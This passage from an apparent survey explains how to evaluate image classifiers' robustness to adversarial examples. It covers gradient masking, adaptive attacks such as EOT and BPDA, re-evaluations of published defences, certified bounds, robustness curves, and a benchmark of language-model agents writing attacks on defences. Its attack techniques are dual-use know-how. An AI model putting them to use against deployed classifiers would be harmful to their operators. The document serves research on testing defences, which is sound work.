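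A broken attack doesn't mean that the network is fragile. Another ResNet-20, trained only on the clear bubbles, kept 100% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at every budget, even 255/255, where a working attack would have lowered it. With the margin loss, accuracy fell to 0% at 255/255 and 50% at 64/255, but it was still 100% at 8/255. So although the cross-entropy attack didn't work on this network, its result at 8/255 happened to match the repaired attack's.

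The one-step FGSM attack also reduced this network's accuracy to 0% at 255/255, while PGD, Auto-PGD and a version of PGD with momentum all left it at 100%. This clearly fails the third test. FGSM's success is a little puzzling because it can't move an image with a zero gradient either, so its run probably differed in some numerical setting.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known case of a defence that looked strong because the attack stopped too early. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under targeted white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

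Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the designers' own code to test a network the designers had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks made the network output the attacker's chosen class. Untargeted attacks lowered accuracy to 0.1%. The designers accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they hadn't released. So the experiment shows that the released network wasn't robust, but the original 27.9% remains unverified.

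Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. On the defended network, the loss surface was sometimes lower and bumpier near the image, and the attack took more steps to cause an error. Doubling the number of steps, as in the fifth sanity test, would probably have revealed the problem.

More steps aren't always enough. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial logit pairing and two related methods. Clean logit pairing applies the same idea to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows the accuracy of MNIST networks under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, with a step size of 0.01 in the first column and 0.2 in the other two.

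| Network's training | 40 steps, 1 start | 200 steps, 1 start | 200 steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Taking more and longer steps roughly halved the first two scores, but most of the remaining apparent robustness disappeared only with thousands of random starts. Mosbach and colleagues found that, for some images, the attack could raise the loss far enough only from a good starting point. The loss surface had many local maxima, and a longer run from a bad start ended at one of them.

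The fourth sanity test would have given a warning here. The SPSA attack, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs, left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the 40-step PGD attack. SPSA also did slightly better than 40-step PGD on the adversarially trained network, leaving it with 92.9% accuracy compared with 95.2%. A gap that small can simply mean that the gradient attack needs better settings, but the 16.5-point gap on the logit-squeezing network is harder to dismiss.

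Adversarial logit pairing itself did better than its ImageNet result suggests. On MNIST, it matched adversarial training even under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for a network trained on equal parts unaltered and adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan's group fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the method may add some robustness, though much less than its designers claimed, and that some of the apparent gain could still be masking.

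### Predicting which models a longer attack will break

Running thousands of restarts on every model takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know which scores a longer attack is likely to overturn. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* studies this for 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Each encoder stayed fixed, and a linear classifier on top of it learned to sort images into the 100 classes of ImageNet-100. "Budget" in the title means computing effort, mainly the number of PGD steps. The perturbation limit stayed at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25.

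Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 200 greatly changed the results for some models. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly under the short attack, but only 8.4% under the long one. For another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, the figure fell by only 2 percentage points. Running the long attack on all the models took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for the short one.

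The prediction uses four numbers that the short attack already produces for each image. $M$ is the true class's lead over its closest rival on the original image. $L$ is the largest fall in that lead that the gradient at the original image predicts within the allowed distance. $D_1$ is the actual fall after one full-length step, and $D_k$ is the fall after $k$ steps. Dividing by $L$ puts models with large and small logits on the same scale:

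$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}.$$

The lead that remains after the attack, also divided by $L$, is

$$m_k=\frac{M-D_k}{L}=\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k,$$

and the image survives if $m_k$ is positive. Only $\rho_k$, called drift, depends on the number of steps. It measures how much further the attack got by recomputing the gradient than by taking one straight step.

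Suppose $M=3$, $L=2$, $D_1=1.5$ and $D_{10}=2.4$. The drift is 0.45, the remaining lead is 0.3, and the attack fails. If 200 steps increase the fall to 3.2, the drift rises to 0.85, the remaining lead drops to −0.1, and the attack succeeds. An attack that gains a lot from taking ten steps instead of one is following a curved route, and more steps may well gain more.

The study compared two results of the 10-step attack, median drift and the share of images that survived, with the percentage points each model lost between 10 and 200 steps. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.811 for drift and −0.006 for survival. Seventeen models lost at least 20 points. If a tester could run the 200-step attack on only 11 models, the 11 with the highest drift would all be among those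 17. Choosing by survival would find 5 of them, about as many as choosing at random.

Survival predicts so little partly because it can be high for opposite reasons. A model may have a large lead that no attack can remove, or a small one that the attack hasn't yet had time to remove. Survival can also be high because the model has already failed on most images and has little accuracy left to lose.

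Drift is better at detecting unfinished searches than at detecting masked gradients. The calculation leaves out any image whose starting gradient is zero, which would have excluded the most informative images in the ballot study. If the one-step and ten-step attacks both get stuck immediately, drift is close to zero and the model appears to need no further testing. The evidence also comes almost entirely from undefended models. Four adversarially robust encoders lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because their leads were far larger than a perturbation of this small ℓ2 size could remove.

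### Testing the attack on a problem with a known answer

Most of the sanity tests compare final scores. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) examine the search itself. They classify failures by how each disrupts a gradient attack's optimisation, including two previously unknown failures that affect many popular implementations. They also define six indicators that detect these failures automatically, and each detected failure has a corresponding fix. They used the indicators to debug and improve evaluations of more than 15 models in three application areas. The ballot study's count of zero gradients is a similar check, because it helps identify the cause of a failure as well as detect it. As with the sanity tests, a search that triggers none of the indicators could still have failed in some other way.

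A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this by planting an adversarial example near each test image:

1. Keep the defended network's feature extractor, which is everything up to its last layer.
2. Draw random points inside the allowed set, and others on its boundary.
3. Fit a new linear last layer that puts the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. The original image belongs with the inner points, so a boundary point in the other class is an adversarial example.
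4. Run the attack on this two-class network and record whether it finds a misclassified image. Do the same with random search.

Every image in this test has a planted adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed on nearly all of them. If it succeeds on only 40%, the high score measured with it for the original defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Random search on the same images shows how hard the planted examples are to find. If it succeeds as often as the attack, they were too easy to find, and the test is a poor measure of the attack.

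Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. For these defences, the test has a second version that reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find images the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both versions.

The planted test checks for masking inside the feature extractor, but it replaces the last layer. In the ballot networks, the problem came from the very large logits that the original last layer produced, and a new layer with smaller logits might have removed it. A tester should therefore also run the ordinary sanity tests on the complete classifier.

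### Exact answers and certified bounds

All these checks look for evidence that an attack has failed. A proof that an image has no adversarial example within the budget removes the need to trust the attack on that image. Counting the images with such a proof gives certified accuracy, which bounds the true value from below:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{measured robust accuracy}.$$

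If attacks fail on 62 out of 100 images and proofs show that the classifier is robust on 20 of those, the true share of robust images is between 20% and 62%. The other 42 images are undecided.

Exact solvers aim to leave no image undecided. In many networks, each unit receives a number $a$ and outputs $y=\max(0,a)$. Suppose that $a$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$ as the image moves through the allowed set. A mixed-integer program describes the unit with a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1:

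$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge a,\qquad y\le us,\qquad y\le a-l(1-s).$$

Setting $s=1$ forces $y=a$, and $s=0$ forces $y=0$. The solver then looks for the image and switch settings with the highest margin loss. If the maximum is negative, the image is robust; otherwise, the solver has found an adversarial example. A unit whose input can't change sign within the allowed set needs no switch, so small budgets make the problem easier.

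*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied this method to small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For two of the MNIST networks, it determined whether each test image had an adversarial example at every budget tried, which gave the networks' exact robust accuracy. The solver found more errors than PGD in every case, so PGD missed adversarial examples even on networks this small.

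The number of possible switch settings doubles with each undecided unit. Certification methods avoid this by solving an easier problem, for instance by letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. The simplified network can produce every output the real one can, plus others. If $l=-1$, $u=1$ and $a=0$, the real unit outputs 0, but the simplified one may output anything up to 0.5. If the simplified network can't be made to misclassify the image, neither can the real one. But the extra possible outputs accumulate from layer to layer, so these methods fail to certify many images that are in fact robust.

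On ordinary networks the resulting gap is wide. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) compares certified radii with the distances at which attacks succeeded on a small MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units:

| Distance | Average certified radius | Average distance found by attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| ℓ2 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
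| ℓ1 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a typical image would be undecided, because the budget is too large for the proof to cover and too small for the attacks to succeed. The averages alone don't show whether the proof's bound or the attacks' bound is further from the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that certified bounds were also very loose on adversarially trained MNIST networks. The bounds were much closer to the exact answer on networks trained to be easy to certify. Even on those networks, PGD's estimate of the error rate at a budget of 0.1 was closer to the exact figure than the certified bound was.

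Training for certification therefore narrows the gap, but it doesn't help much with testing somebody else's defence because, as Mosbach and colleagues point out, the special training may interfere with that defence. It also reduces robustness. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than certified ones. Certification on ImageNet then worked only for small budgets, and exact verification was often out of reach even for networks of modest size. Faster computers and better solvers raise these limits, but an exact solver's worst-case workload still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

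A tester with a large network can still get some use from an exact solver by training a small version of the same defence and running both the solver and the attack on it. The difference between the two scores is the attack's error on the small network. If the error is large, the attack needs improvement before the tester uses it on the full network.

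## Adapting the search to a defence

Standard attacks such as PGD are designed for a classifier that is one fixed function of the image, with a useful gradient. Many defences don't meet these conditions, because they add random noise on every run, clean the image before classifying it, or reject images that look suspicious. Even a correctly implemented standard attack can be the wrong test of such a defence, because it maximises the loss of a function that the defended system doesn't compute. The tester then needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence.

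### The fixed-budget problem for three kinds of defence

A randomised classifier can give the same image a different loss on every run. Let $r$ stand for the random choices in one run. The attacker can't know them in advance, so the goal becomes the highest average loss, and the attack estimates its gradient from $n$ runs:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbb E_r\big[L_r(x',y)\big],\qquad \nabla\,\mathbb E_r[L_r(x',y)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla L_{r_i}(x',y).$$

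Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT). If the true slope for a pixel is 1 and the randomness adds errors with a standard deviation of 5, a single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 100 runs gives it 98% of the time.

Testing a randomised classifier also requires a new definition of success. Suppose the classifier gets an unaltered image wrong on 5% of runs. An attack that checks the label after each of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error, even if its perturbations do nothing. In a fairer test, the attack chooses one altered image, and the tester runs the classifier on it many times with fresh randomness and records the share of correct answers. Robust accuracy is then the average of these shares over the test images. If a real attacker could submit the same image repeatedly, one error might be enough to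 count as success, but the tester should then apply the same rule to unaltered images.

Some defences clean the image with a function $g$ before a network $f$ classifies it. The attack should then maximise $L(f(g(x')),y)$, because $g$ may remove perturbations found by attacking $f$ alone. This requires passing the gradient through $g$, which is impossible if $g$ has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses $g$ in the forward pass and replaces it with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. The crudest replacement is the identity function, which treats the cleaned image as if it were the input.

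Suppose the cleaning step rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the true slope there is zero. If the attack substitutes the identity for rounding when it computes the gradient, the result can show that a brighter pixel would help, and the attack keeps brightening it. A budget of 8/255 is enough to move the pixel from 0.43 past 0.45, where the rounded value jumps to 0.5.

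Approximating a long cleaning process with a shorter one can also help an attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a defence that applies JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs 50 times in a row. Accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it computed them through only one, about the same as for a defence that compresses once. Some of these researchers had earlier argued that repeated compression makes the defence stronger.

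Where a defence can reject an input, the altered image has to be both misclassified and accepted. Let $D(x')$ be a detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ the highest score it accepts. Using the margin loss $M$ from the first section, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\ \min\big(M(x'),\ \tau-D(x')\big).$$

The maximum is zero or more exactly when the allowed set contains an accepted, misclassified image. Adding the two terms is less reliable because a rejected image can have a higher sum than a successful one. For example, an image with a margin loss of 10 that exceeds the detector's threshold by 2 is rejected but has a sum of 8, while an image with a margin loss of 1 that is 1 below the threshold succeeds with a sum of only 2. A detector that rejected everything would be impossible to fool, so the score must also account for the share of unaltered images that the defence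 rejects.

### Thirteen defences and the attacks that worked

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Nearly all the designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the original attack might have failed, tested it, and revised the attack. They got past all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

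The table covers the image defences whose figures are directly comparable. The budget was about 8/255 for most of them and 0.01 for the ensemble trained for diversity.

| Defence | Attack that worked | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | Slopes averaged over 20,000 small random perturbations | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Detector that compares logits with and without noise | Copying the logits of a real image from another class | 71.4% | 0% |
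| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | Removing operations that spoiled the gradient, then targeting each wrong class | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Longer steps, more of them, restarts and a second attack | 48% | 0% |
| Averaging over random blends with other images | Gradients averaged over the blends | 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier with one detector per class | Fooling the classifier and only the target class's detector | 30% | 11% |

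For the detector in the second row, the figures are the share of altered images it caught. It adds noise to an image and measures how far the logits move, assuming that they move more for adversarial examples. Its designers had attacked it with PGD, averaging over the noise, but had little success. PGD keeps raising the loss, so it tends to produce images that the network classifies with abnormal confidence, which makes them detectable. Images from minimum-distance attacks are detectable for the opposite reason, since they lie beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label.

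Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a real image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

the squared distance between the two images' logits. The altered image then had about the same confidence as an ordinary photograph. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged this objective over the noise. The designers had used the averaging too, but with an objective that the detector could exploit.

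A related detector accepts only images that keep their label under random noise and lie close to a decision boundary. Its designers attacked it with a weighted sum of four loss terms, two of which had no usable gradient. The successful attack instead made a confidently misclassified image, then used binary search between that image and the original to find one with both properties the detector checks for. Accuracy fell below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

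One of the remaining defences used a network that had learned to place each class near its own target point. The attack used distances to those points instead of cross-entropy, which brought accuracy below 0.5%. Another defence combined four loss terms per class, but only one had much influence on the result. The attack targeted that term and copied the class scores of real images to pass the defence's detector, reducing accuracy to 1%. EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision, decides by majority vote. The attack averaged the networks' probabilities instead, which gave a smoother objective and reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

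A defence that compresses images to resist ℓ0 attacks added no measurable robustness. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy at 8/255. The speech defence only slightly increased the distortion needed for an attack.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an attack should stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent on an objective suited to the defence, with components added only where something simpler has failed. Each extra loss term or approximation can introduce an error, and many generic attacks may all share the same unsuitable objective. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to detectors. The objective mattered less for the ensemble trained for diversity,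 where ordinary PGD with better settings cut accuracy from 48% to 7% before a second attack broke the defence completely.

The study leaves open the possibility that the ideas behind the defences are useful. The defence that blends images still had 43.9% accuracy, but the adversarially trained network it was added to had 42.5% without it. In several other cases, combining a defence with adversarial training gave a weaker network than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used during training couldn't find strong adversarial examples with the defence in place.

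### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed using one as a defence. Their method adds noise to the incoming image to mask the perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. This cleaning is random and takes many steps, so an attacker has to average over runs and compute a gradient through the whole process.

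Lee and Kim adapted their attack to Nie's defence in 2023. On ImageNet at 4/255, they measured 38.71% accuracy for Nie's defence and 42.15% for their own improved version of it. Räber and colleagues describe Nie's defence as defeated, which is rather strong, since it still scored higher than an adversarially trained network (33.20%) in the same comparison. They also point out that Lee and Kim tested the improved version only with the attack that had worked on the original.

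In their own first attempt on the improved version, they trained a small network to imitate the cleaning step and used its gradients, but accuracy at 8/255 was 69%, no lower than without an attack. The diffusion model can return visibly different pictures for the same input, which the small network probably couldn't reproduce.

The second attempt used Lee and Kim's attack, with gradients taken through the full computation. To make that feasible, Räber and colleagues cut the defence to nine diffusion steps, which weakened it. They started with 64 correctly classified images and ran 100 attack steps at 8/255. Over the last 50 steps, the defence classified an average of 28.1% correctly. Multiplying this by the defence's 70.7% accuracy on unaltered images gives a robust accuracy of 19.9%.

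The second test doubled the budget and weakened the defence, so its 19.9% is not directly comparable with the claimed 42.15%. The experiment does show how much the definition of success matters. Only 14.1% of the 64 images were classified correctly at every step, half the average figure. This lower figure counts errors from unlucky draws, so it is a better measure of robustness against an attacker with many tries than against one with a single try.

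The main obstacle to a better answer is the amount of computation required. The successful attack processed about 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so attacking 1,000 images would take one processor two months. Gradients that take this much computation limit how thoroughly anyone has tested these defences, but they aren't evidence of robustness.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its re-evaluation

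In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published networks by 5 and 9 points.

The defence makes four copies of each image, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, and adds random noise, shifts and colour changes. A single network processes the whole stack, and separate linear classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax combines their logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. In the released code, the final score for a class is the third-highest value left, so one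 or two fooled layers can't easily decide the result. The layer that supplies this value keeps changing as the image changes, so the gradient is a poor guide.

The claim was plausible because attacks on the network produced changes that resembled the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model with human-interpretable attacks will also be robust.

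In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. They ran every test ten times and averaged the scores. They also attacked images that the classifier initially got wrong, since it might get them right on another run.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
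|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax from the gradient computation gave the largest single improvement on CIFAR-10. The attack still tested its images on the real defence, so every success counts. None of the techniques was new. The original attack passed the planted-example test from the previous section only 60% of the time, which would have been a warning. The final attack required a lot of computation, with up to 400 steps and 100 draws per step, or as many as 40,000 gradients per image.

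This test did not use the original paper's strongest networks, which weren't public. That explains why AutoAttack gave 61.8% on CIFAR-10 instead of 72%. Fort later reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version under correctly bounded adaptive attacks. That might still be less than half of the original 48%, so the two sides now disagree mainly about how much robustness remains within a modest range. The re-evaluation also weakens the argument from interpretable attacks, because a network whose robust accuracy on these tests was at most slightly over 10% also produced such attacks.

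The first version of the re-evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero, was wrong. Fort found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results. As a safeguard, the attack now saves its final images, and a separate program measures their distance from the originals and runs the unmodified defence on them.

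### Compression that keeps some accuracy

Not every cleaning defence collapses under an adaptive attack. Räber and colleagues tested several programs that compress and decompress an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Some are designed only to reproduce the original closely. Others are also designed for realism, so they replace detail lost in compression with plausible invented detail, such as the texture of leaves.

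The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, for three ways of getting a gradient through the compression. CRDR has an adjustable realism setting, while JPEG and the learned compression program Hyperprior have none.

| Compression | No attack | Its own gradient | Identity | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
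| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior looks perfectly robust to attacks that use its own gradient but has almost no robustness to attacks that use an imitation. Against CRDR, attacks that use its own gradient work best. A tester who chose either method in advance would have badly overestimated one of the defences. A further attack that computed gradients at a different realism setting lowered the high-realism score only to 34.50%.

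Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these defences genuinely harder to attack. But their attacks through CRDR's own gradient used only ten steps, and accuracy depends heavily on the number of steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, the high-realism version had 36.10% accuracy after 10 steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. The low-realism version fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. Accuracy had nearly levelled off by 400 steps, and high-realism accuracy fell to 1.30% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, so the search was at least making progress.

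The 19% accuracy that remains under attack is reasonable evidence that this kind of compression gives an ordinary network some protection at 4/255, but weaker evidence that realism is the cause. The high-realism version also classifies more unaltered images correctly, 62% compared with 46%, which accounts for part of its lead. It still keeps a larger share of its original accuracy under attack, 31% compared with 17%. All the attacks aimed at misclassification used cross-entropy, so a margin loss or many restarts might lower both figures. When the defence ran CRDR repeatedly, attacks worked better with gradients from fewer rounds than with exact gradients, which suggests that some gradient masking remains.

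CRDR also doesn't make already robust networks more robust. Placing it in front of eleven leading networks from RobustBench lowered every network's accuracy under attack. The best network's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 70.66% to 66.76%.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool would be able to evaluate defences comprehensively, because someone has to design each attack by hand. They had fixed programs such as AutoAttack in mind. A language model that can read a defence's code and write a new attack is a different kind of tool. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language models do this.

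AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break defences for image classifiers. A search of over 600,000 papers found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Only 46 of them ran, mostly because the others depended on outdated or undocumented software. Some papers had more than one implementation, which brought the total to 51. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, where the code is deliberately clean and easy to analyse. For each defence, an agent has to produce 1,000 altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Some defences may be robust enough to stay above that threshold against any attack, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

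The agent runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the best of the first group on real code, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. It often got stuck on cleaning steps that it couldn't rewrite in differentiable form. In other cases, it produced a useless gradient and never found the fault. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

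| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the later conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues. Opus 4 was released in mid-2025, so today's much stronger models would probably break more defences. Many of the failures were ordinary software problems, which newer models handle far better.

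In the first set of tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At similar prices, a designer has little excuse for publishing a robustness claim without an automated adaptive attack, and anyone can re-test defences that nobody has examined since publication. But an agent may fail because it has trouble with the software. The Claude 3.7 agent never got a working version of the classifier for 20 of the 51 real-world defences, so its failure on them is not evidence of robustness. A designer who reports that an agent failed should also report how far it got and whether its attack could break a weakened version of the defence.

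## Measuring robustness across all budgets

Robust accuracy at one budget depends only on whether each image's robustness radius is above or below that budget. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve, which shows how the radii are distributed. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. With $N$ test images, it drops in steps of $1/N$, one at each image's radius.

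### Two models and three budgets

Suppose model A's radii on five test images are 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1, in units of 1/255, and model B's are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 14.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy at 12/255 | 0% | 20% |
| Mean radius | 5.8/255 | 7.6/255 |
| Median radius | 9/255 | 6/255 |

A tester who used only the usual budget of 8/255 would find model A much more robust, but model B is more robust at 4/255 and 12/255. The curves cross at 6/255 and 9/255. Which model is better also depends on whether one compares means or medians.

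The mean radius is the area under the curve. Each image adds a strip of height $1/N$ that runs from zero to its radius, so

$$\int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r(x_i).$$

A score based on the whole area is therefore an average radius, so a few very robust images can raise it a lot. Without the image at 14/255, model B's mean would be 6/255.

### Two ways to draw the curve

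A tester can run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several budgets, and each run gives one point on the curve of accuracy against budget. The true curve never rises, so the accuracy at 6/255 must lie between the accuracies at 4/255 and 8/255. For model B, this means only that the accuracy at 6/255 is between 20% and 100%.

Carlini and colleagues suggest reducing computation by using binary search to find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each image. If that budget is below 16/255, six attack runs locate it to within 0.25/255, whereas testing every budget at that spacing would take 64. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) draws its curves this way.

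The alternative is to run a minimum-distance attack, such as FAB, once on each image. Sorting the distances gives the entire curve.

With either method, the measured curve lies on or above the true one, because attacks can only overestimate a radius. Repeated halving can add to the error because, if the attack misses an adversarial example at 8/255, the search tests only larger budgets from then on.

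Distances for individual images also let us compare models on the same image, which the curve can't do because sorting discards which image each distance belongs to. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested kernel machines, which classify a new image by its similarity to the training images. They used repeated halving to find each model's distances on 388 pictures of clothing that every model classified correctly, then divided one model's distance by another's for each picture. On the median picture, a kernel machine with no adversarial training withstood a larger perturbation than two adversarially trained neural networks did.

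### Curves that cross

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared 16 defences using curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a model's full behaviour. But when Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that only five covered a wide range of budgets. Twelve reported results at a single budget and five at a few.

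They then showed what testing at a single budget can miss, using small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had released. Two of the networks were trained with maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. The table gives their robust accuracy under PGD.

| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for several norms |
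|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the four at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Some of this reversal comes from testing well beyond the budgets used in training. The network that combined MMR with adversarial training, for example, was trained with a budget of 2/255.

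In principle, two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Their construction places points on a line at alternating distances from the two classifiers' thresholds, so the classifiers alternate in losing accuracy as the budget grows. Testing at a finite set of budgets therefore can't guarantee how classifiers rank at other budgets, though the proof doesn't show that the rankings of real networks change this often.

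A curve can also show that a network has been fitted to the test budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of two networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just far enough for the images to pass the test at that budget. Model A would be an extreme case, since three of its five radii are just above 8/255.

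### How the norm changes the curve

For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, derive this from the formulas for the distance to a flat boundary:

$$r_\infty=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1},\qquad r_2=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad r_1=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_\infty}.$$

The numerator is the same in all three fractions, and the denominators don't depend on the image. So for the three-pixel classifier used earlier, every image's ℓ1 radius is exactly twice its ℓ∞ radius, as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1.

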